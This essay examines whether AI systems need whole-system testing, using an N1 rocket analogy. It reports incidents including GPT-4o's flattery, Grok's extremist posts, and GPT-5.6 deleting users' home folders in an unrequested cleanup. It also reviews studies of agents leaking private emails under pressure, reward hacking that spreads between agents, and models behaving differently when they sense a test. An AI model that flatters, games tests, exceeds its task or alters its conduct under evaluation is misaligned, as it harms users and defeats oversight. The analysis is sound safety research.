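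The system may also change after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later, partly because it had changed how the safeguards on frontier language-model development worked. After the change, flagged requests went to an Opus model instead. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards, because it no longer applied. The change may well have been an improvement, but the system available on 11 June differed slightly from the one described at launch.

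Users can notice such changes without knowing what caused them. In July, according to paddo, many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group found within a day that the model had not changed, and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

When developers change the model itself, they sometimes repeat much of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update to two existing models, again covers harmful requests, hidden instructions, hallucinations and alignment. Changes to a system prompt, a tool description or serving software are smaller and more frequent, so a company has less reason to publish a new card for each, but any of them can alter how the system's parts interact.

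### What the rules require

The law in Europe and the United States mostly concerns models, and much of it requires disclosure instead of a particular test.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a test. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a misuser would. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. The duty applies to the model, but under the code, developers should test it in the setting where they expect people to use it, with equivalent scaffolds and tools, and take account of the products they plan to build. The model test therefore covers part of the deployment stack, but developers don't have to test each finished product. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, includes model evaluations, independent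 outside assessors and monitoring after release, which are the main components of such a regime.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must also address risks from using models internally. But the law does not prescribe a test, so a developer that openly reports a narrow set of evaluations could comply.

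New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own testing procedures, but it is much too infrequent to test every release.

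Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also made voluntary commitments under an accord with the White House. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors of internal controls examine how a company makes and checks its decisions, which is different from running the email assistant on a copied mailbox.

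None of these rules requires a general whole-system test before release. Developers do run tests with tools and filters, partly because of the EU's approach and partly because of their own policies.

### The developers' case and the critics' reply

Developers can reasonably say that they no longer test only the bare model before release. OpenAI ships GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and it can test its own products before customers see them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from actual use of earlier systems and on others written by people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic publishes its safety results, as well as results that make Fable look worse than Mythos.

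Developers also turn failures into new tests. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and the opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The critics question how informative such results are. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether a good score reflects good behaviour or training that taught a model to game the benchmark. Companies also seldom make claims about risk in a standard form that outsiders could clearly confirm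 or refute. If she is right, an auditor would need to do more than confirm that a company ran the tests it listed.

A more specific complaint is that the models can often tell when someone is testing them. An AI judge reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, along with readings of the model's internal states. It found that in 43 per cent of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might take a risk because it thinks the situation isn't real.

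An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem the N1 did not have because a rocket engine cannot detect its test stand. This problem weakens the developers' case more than a missing test would. A developer can add a test with tools or a simulated office, but if the model treats the office as fake, including more of the system in the test will not make the result reliable.

OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* six days after release to explain how the test inspired by the Hugging Face incident related to the model's training. It also added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The 0 per cent result is good evidence of how the model behaves in that test, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in an unfamiliar scaffold.

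### Where premise 4 holds

Anthropic and OpenAI generally do whole-system testing of their own products before release. Both companies run models with tools, test safeguards in place and study use inside the company before a public launch. A defender of the N1 argument could still object that these tests are short or artificial, but that objection is about the quality of the tests, whereas the N1 programme never fired the complete Block A on the ground.

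Many AI systems that customers assemble go into use before anyone has tested the whole system. The developer tested the model and perhaps a similar scaffold, but the exact combination first runs when the customer uses it, sometimes on the day of release. An assistant with months of accumulated memory has also not been tested as a whole. Changing a prompt, a filter or the serving software creates another untested system unless someone repeats the tests.

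Testing before release now covers groups of agents, but only partly. OpenAI looked for unintended communication between agents before releasing GPT-6 Astra, but a trial with a few agents covers only a small sample of the groups that customers can build. The published material on Google's earlier models is not enough to judge whether Google tested Gemini 4 in this way.

Premise 4 should therefore be narrowed to the claim that developers test their own products as systems, though imperfectly, and then release a component that other people build into systems nobody has tested. The N1 had no second group of builders. Customers are partly responsible for the missing test, since they are often the only ones able to run it.

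## AI failures that arose from the combination of parts

Systems that customers assemble may be the least tested, but the best-documented AI failures come from products that developers built and tested themselves. These failures are relevant to the first half of premise 5, the claim that AI systems fail as the N1 did, because of how their parts affect one another. Several failures from 2025 and 2026 fit that description well, but one of the best known fits it less well than it first appears to.

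To locate a fault, it helps to imagine keeping the model fixed and changing everything around it. If the fault remains, it is in the model, and a component test could in principle have found it. If the fault disappears, either another part was broken or the parts combined badly.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea they shared and supported delusions and destructive plans.

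OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that several changes to the model's training probably combined to make it flatter users. In one stage of training, software scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

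As a made-up example, suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. The honest answer still scores 1.8 points higher after any one change and 0.6 points higher after any two, so each change and each pair passes its test. With all three changes, the flattering answer scores 0.6 points higher.

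OpenAI tested the combined model as well as the individual changes, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users tried it and liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody flagged flattery, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, and later said that this decision was wrong.

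The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This case is weaker support for premise 5 than it looks. The changes combined during training to produce a single faulty model. A tester could have found the flattery by asking that model the right questions, with no tools or scaffold attached. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory made flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

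A sillier fault came from a single reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered at the time produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

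OpenAI found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured answers with creature words, such as "goblin", in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined. The Nerdy system prompt explained part of the habit, but goblins also became more common in training samples without that prompt, so the habit had become part of the model. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins again, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

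### Old instructions in Grok's code

For hours on 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic conspiracy theories on the social network X. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. xAI, the Elon Musk company that developed Grok, blamed the software around the model.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, explained the failure in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that an unintended update to code upstream of the model had reactivated old instructions for the bot to "tell it like it is" and match the user's tone. The bot combined these instructions with posts from X, so an extremist thread could produce an extremist reply. Lim wrote that xAI had not altered the model and that other services using it were unaffected.

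The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the bot's new system prompt.

If Lim's account is right, this is a clear interaction failure, because the same model behaved acceptably elsewhere and the old instructions did no harm while inactive. But the account also suited xAI, since deleting a few lines of code is much easier than retraining a model. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could be a fault in the model as well as in its instructions. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reported that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it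 not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thought that Grok's training had probably contributed too.

These explanations can all be partly true. A model had to be capable of producing such posts before an instruction could bring them out. In any case, xAI could have tested the updated bot on copies of hostile threads from X. Lim wrote that xAI conducts extensive evaluations before any update, but if it tested this one, it evidently didn't run the bot's new code on threads like these. She also promised more testing before release.

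Grok 4, a new version that Musk announced the day after the posts, had a related problem. According to xAI's explanation, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web when someone asked for one. It found a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler" and used that in its answer. Looking up an unknown fact is normally sensible, and the search tool had returned a real result. xAI adjusted the prompts.

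A test a week earlier could have shown that Grok 4 searched the web for facts about itself, but could not have produced that answer because the meme did not yet exist.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's Claude models were already in public use when their answers began to get worse in August 2025. The company's technical account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the software and machines that ran the models.

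The first fault began on 5 August, when the routing software sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up those servers for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its machines made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

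The rate of misrouting depended heavily on where a customer got the model. It peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

The second, simpler fault was a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to characters that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese text appeared in the middle of English answers. Because the fault came from a badly configured part, it hardly counts as an interaction failure.

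The third fault is the most similar of the three to the N1's wiring problems. Claude produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The serving software picks each token from a list of the most probable ones. On one type of chip, some steps in this process used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format is less precise and rounds both 0.3000 and 0.3005 to roughly 0.3008. Two tokens could therefore have equal probabilities in one step and different ones in another, and sometimes the most probable token dropped off the list.

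In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an occasional missing token. On 26 August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had hidden for eight months. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

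In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations, which included benchmarks and safety tests, "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. With the third fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

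Users noticed first, and Anthropic thanked them in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's status page, for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. On 4 September, engineers fixed the routing, 30 days after the fault began, and started undoing the third fault, nine days after it appeared. They took two more weeks to finish installing the routing fix everywhere.

Tests of small parts might also have helped Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of code by themselves. He complained that Anthropic planned to rely even more on broad evaluations. He has a point about the third fault, because feeding known probabilities into the token-picking code, using many batch sizes, would have been a more direct way to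 find it than grading Claude's essays. Such a test could not have found the misrouted requests. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service to catch those.

### A bug that passed every test

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that nobody could trust it with complex engineering any more, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic later traced the complaints to three product changes, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail the testing that missed them.

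One change, on 26 March, involved Claude's reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it answers. Claude Code normally sends earlier reasoning back to the model with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores recent prompts in a cache, which makes repeated requests cheaper. The cached copy expires when a user leaves a session idle. Since the software would then have to process the whole prompt again anyway, engineers decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

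After one long break, the code kept deleting older reasoning on every later turn, so each new request included only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning for the current job. Claude Code carried on with less and less record of what it was doing, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The altered prompts also no longer matched the cached ones, which is probably why people used up their allowances faster than expected.

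Anthropic traced the bug to the interaction between Claude Code's handling of context, the company's programming interface and the model's extended reasoning. The change that caused it had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run a product from start to finish) and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, much as two stopped engines may have kept the first N1 from rolling. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release.

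A simple test would have caught this fault. Someone would have had to leave a session alone for an hour, return to it and check the stored reasoning over several turns, but no one had a reason to try that. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the related code they needed for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic didn't release Opus 4.7 until 16 April, three weeks after the faulty change, but better automated review may make some of these bugs easier to catch in future.

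The other two changes had more ordinary explanations. One was a product decision. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown much faster answers with slightly worse results, but it underestimated the loss in quality. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

On 16 April Anthropic released a system prompt with an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but combined with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the model's coding worse. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. These tests of the model with its prompt could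 clearly have found the problem before release.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April as compensation.

### GPT-5.6 and the deleted home folders

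In July 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted files that people wanted to keep. The developer Joey Kudish said that it finished his task correctly, then started a cleanup he had never requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete location to a second agent, which began deleting files from his home directory, as eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported. Kudish had backups, but other developers reported losing files permanently, and some reported losing whole production databases.

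Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, investigated a handful of reports of deleted files and described the most common chain of events in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a barrier that confines a program to certain files) or an automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to point HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the personal folder.

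The damage began with the model's own mistake rather than with sound parts combining badly, but the same mistake inside a sandbox would probably have done the user little harm. The second N1 failed in a similar way. One pump exploded, and because of the stage's layout, this led to the loss of the rocket and its pad. Codex's users, however, had switched the protection off themselves, in a mode that OpenAI offered. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes that mode as inherently risky but adds that users would not have expected the deletions from it.

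OpenAI had published a warning in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, which reports that in coding tasks the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although rates remained low. The Decoder, citing the card, adds that system prompts urging the model to be especially persistent made this tendency worse.

OpenAI had also run a test for destructive actions. Testers placed a user's changes and data in the model's working environment, then measured whether the model could finish the task without overwriting them. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary prompts. For GPT-5.6, it dropped those prompts and trained the model to avoid overwriting instead. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also counted finishing the task.

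OpenAI had tested for a closely related danger, in a setup without the old cautious prompts, but the test did not measure whether the model would delete a user's whole home folder with every protection off. Testers could check this on disposable computers, but they might need a great many runs. Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare without giving a figure. If one session in 100,000 ended this way, testers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They would need far fewer if they chose jobs that involve temporary folders and cleanup, but they would first have to suspect that such jobs were risky.

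OpenAI repaired several parts of the system. On 16 July it expanded the list of destructive commands that Codex blocks even when the user has approved everything (Vaughan, 2026, *The Agentic Blast Radius*). Sottiaux also promised new instructions for the model and a push towards safer settings, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. A later summary, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, also lists further safety training for the model.

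### Why testing missed these faults

A failure can be missed because nobody ran a suitable test, because somebody overruled the test's warning, or because no feasible test would have caught the fault. The N1 argument is strongest in the first case. A company that ignores a warning needs a better way of making decisions, and more testing may only produce more warnings that it ignores.

| Failure | Why it reached users | Would a whole-system test have shown it? | Time to first repair |
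|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI overruled testers' doubts and had no measure of flattery | Yes, if it measured flattery, but so would a test of the model alone | 3 days |
| Grok's posts on X | A suitable test was apparently absent | Very probably, using hostile threads | 16 hours, when xAI disabled the bot |
| Claude's misrouted requests | No continuous quality tests on the live service | Not before the model's release; the fault came later | 30 days |
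| Claude's missing tokens | Tests were not sensitive enough | Perhaps, but a narrow test of the token-picking code suited it better | 9 days |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | It passed every test Anthropic ran | Only if testers thought to leave a session idle | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limits | The set of tests was too narrow | Yes | 4 days |
| GPT-5.6's deletions | OpenAI knew of a related tendency and judged the rate low | Perhaps, with many runs or well-chosen jobs | 7 days after the system card |

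"Overruled" describes the GPT-4o decision exactly, because OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts and released the update anyway. The word is a little harsh for GPT-5.6. OpenAI disclosed a general tendency and accepted it at a low rate, but did not specifically predict deleted home folders in the published card.

None of these failures clearly belongs in the third group. Grok 4's answer about its surname comes closest, because the web page that led to it appeared so late. For most of the others, engineers could describe a test that was easy to run once they knew the cause. Judging the failures with that knowledge is generous, because people who don't yet know the cause have to choose among countless easy tests.

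Failures are easier to recognize in a rocket stage than in an AI system. If engineers had fired Block A on a rig, they would have noticed a fire even if they had not predicted one. By contrast, GPT-4o's flattery was visible to the people who tested it, and many of them gave it good marks. Claude's lost reasoning looked like ordinary forgetfulness. A useful test of an AI system therefore needs to run all the parts together and include a measure that separates bad results from good ones.

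Most of these faults also came in updates to products already in use. A single thorough test at launch would have missed them, so the premise is much more plausible if "before release" means before every change to the system.

### How common such failures are

These cases show that the pattern exists but can't establish how often it occurs. This section includes them because they seemed to involve several parts and because a company explained them publicly. It leaves out faults that companies fixed quietly or that users never noticed.

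Incident databases do not yet fill that gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Its entry on the file deletions, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), records that several developers lost data. It does not give the number of people affected or the number who used the model safely, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

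In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex was getting worse, and OpenAI put a team on the problem full-time for a week. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and results declined when Codex summarised a long conversation several times. A bug in how the software constrained the model's output made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team concluded that other suspected causes were harmless, such as two extra blank-line characters in the text sent to the model.

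OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year. It withdrew one because the updated model flattered users. Five updates are far too few to establish a failure rate, and companies rarely publish how many smaller changes they make without trouble.

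## What whole-system tests of AI find and what they miss

Engineers who know why a product failed can usually name a test that would have caught the fault. The second half of premise 5 makes the stronger claim that testing the whole system would catch such faults before anyone knows about them. Three experiments from 2026 help to judge this claim. Two compared models working alone with the same models in a larger system and found differences, although in one of them the test format produced much of the difference. The third tested only complete systems.

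### The same questions in four set-ups

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras put the same safety questions to six models that were current in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. Each model answered directly and through three simple scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered them separately and combined the results.

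The questions tested for social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and the ability to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras scored 60,112 answers. With no scaffold, 75.9 per cent were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered that figure by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin he had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

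Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the choices, so this result doesn't prove that a common type of scaffold makes models less safe. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs. The original question included lettered options in 75 of them, but only 8 of the 423 smaller questions did. The model was usually answering open questions, and the final step had to turn those answers back into a letter.

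Changing the question format can shift a score even without a scaffold. When Gringras gave five of the models the same sycophancy questions in two formats, they resisted the user's opinion 33.7 per cent of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3 per cent of the time in open-ended form. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because software scored the multiple-choice answers by their letters while another model judged the open-ended ones.

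He then took 200 of the questions about bias and misconceptions and put the answer options back into every smaller question. Opus 4.6 regained 91 per cent of what it had lost under map-reduce, DeepSeek V3.2 66 per cent, Mistral Large 2 63 per cent and GPT-5.2 40 per cent. Llama 4 regained nothing. The missing options therefore explain a good part, but not all, of the drop for four models. A company whose customers never ask multiple-choice questions might see a much smaller drop, or none.

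The average also hides large differences between models. These are the results for sycophancy, without Gemini 3 Pro, because the wrong version of that model had answered those questions:

| Model | Resisted the user's opinion, no scaffold | Resisted it under map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
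| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A customer who put Opus 4.6 into the scaffold would have got a much more sycophantic assistant than the test of the bare model suggested, while one who used Llama 4 would have got a less sycophantic one. The bottom row alone shows neither effect and makes it look as if the scaffold made no difference. These results are a good reason to test each combination of model and scaffold, and an equally good reason to reject a general rule that scaffolds make models unsafe, since that rule would be wrong about Llama 4.

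Gringras found a possible reason for the split. When the smaller questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinion, 74.6 per cent of answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3 per cent when they didn't. Opus 4.6 repeated such details for half of the questions and Llama 4 for only a quarter. He noticed this pattern after collecting the data, so it still needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

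The critic was meant to make the system safer, but it also had the hidden effect of making the models less accurate on some of the bias questions. On those that come with a passage containing the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when a critic reviewed the models' work. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of steps the same and changed only how strongly the instructions warned about bias. With the strongest warning, accuracy on the bias questions fell by another 22 points for Mistral Large 2 but only 2.3 for Opus 4.6.

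Gringras built these basic scaffolds for the study, without live tools, and the questions measured what models wrote, not what they did. He also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which is a possible source of bias. With Opus excluded from the results, the overall drop under map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

### Six agents with email accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging, tools and a lasting memory. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual computer, on which it could run any command. Each had a human owner, but other people could also write to it by email or on the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI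 researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher posing as a colleague of the agent's owner asked for a social security number contained in one of the owner's emails. The agent refused, but when asked for the full text of the emails, it sent them with the social security number, a bank account number and medical details included. A tester who asked the model alone for the number would have recorded a correct refusal.

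In another case, someone other than the owner emailed an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, and after more pressure it wiped its whole local email set-up. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The missing tool helped cause this failure, so testers could reproduce it only with the same incomplete set of tools.

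Some failures occurred only when agents interacted. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Other failures could be found with a single agent if testers waited long enough. When a researcher asked an agent to keep watching a file, it started two background programs with no instruction to stop, then reported that the setup was complete.

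Testers found these faults without having to predict that a delete tool would be missing. This is the main advantage of letting people freely use a complete system, and it partly answers the objection that testers must already suspect a fault to find it.

The study cannot show how common such failures are, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and published no failure rates. They also describe attacks that failed, such as a request for help faking an email's sender. The agents had unusual freedom, since they could use their tools without limits and rewrite their own instructions, and the software was so unreliable that scheduled tasks often did not run. A finished commercial product would presumably resist some of these attacks.

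No one tried the same requests on the bare models, either. One agent agreed to delete its records and leave the chat server after a researcher kept accusing it of violating people's privacy. The model might have given in to the same pressure in an ordinary conversation, in which case a component test would have been enough to find the problem.

### Cheating that spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the rates and comparisons that *Agents of Chaos* lacks. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each design and prediction in writing beforehand. Each agent was one model session that submitted work.

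The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

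Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven per cent of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed the code teammates submitted in the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. The share of agents that cheated was 4 per cent when the file contained only honest work and 94 per cent when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

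The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A company that tested these agents one at a time would have judged them fairly honest, then seen nearly all of them cheat in a team. Of the three experiments, this one supports premise 5 most directly.

But part of the apparent team effect came from the wording of the prompt. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33 per cent of the team agents already cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the teams' prompt, which told agents that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents given an empty file and no such sentence. Testing one agent with the full prompt would have exposed this problem.

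Many of the later experiments did not use live teams either. Vaid copied a real cheater's code into the shared file, gave the file to new agents and changed one detail at a time. These tests resemble the laboratory work that reproduced KORD's false alarm with real cables but without firing any engines. They take fewer resources than running the whole system, and their results are easier to interpret. But Vaid could copy a real cheat only because the live teams had already produced one.

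Ordinary safeguards worked less well than one might expect. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

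Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

The effect did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in those networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat. The 94 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how office assistants would behave, but it is a good reason to test them when they can see one another's work.

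### A finished job can hide a failure

Vaid could count the cheats because the problems were designed to make cheating visible. Most real work has no built-in way to detect it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that managed rented computers for MontyCloud, a cloud-services company. The agents completed their tasks but departed from company policies or expected checks. The existing assessments missed this because the departures appeared only when the system was running.

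The researchers then tested a group of agents on three realistic jobs. They recorded whether the agents completed their tasks, and also whether each agent consulted the policy first, chose the right tools in the right order and found the relevant information in its memory. The additional checks revealed substantial failures, especially in the use of tools and memory, that the completion results did not show.

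In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and similarly found that many apparent failures of the model began elsewhere in the system. Testers could record each component's failures and still miss those at the boundaries between components. Jarmak also cites 1,750 test runs in which one model submitted work every time but, according to an independent check, solved only 44 per cent of the tasks.

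A whole-system test that measures only whether the job got done can therefore pass a system that broke the rules while doing it. The scoring method can also change the findings. Gringras calculated that detecting refusals by keyword search would have led him to invent, reverse or overstate four of five exploratory findings. On this evidence, the second half of premise 5 holds for failures that occur during the test and that the testers can recognise.

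### Eight tests for twenty tools

To be found, a failure also has to occur during the test. Block A had one arrangement of engines, pipes and wiring at any given time, which engineers could have test-fired. An assistant with twenty optional tools has 1,048,576 possible arrangements, because each tool can be on or off. If a fault could occur in just one of them, testing would have little hope of finding it.

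But many faults need only two particular settings, such as one tool on and another off, and eight well-chosen test runs are enough to cover every such pair for up to 35 tools. Testers switch every tool off in the first run. In the other seven, each tool is on exactly four times, and no two tools are on in the same four runs. The limit is 35 tools because there are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven.

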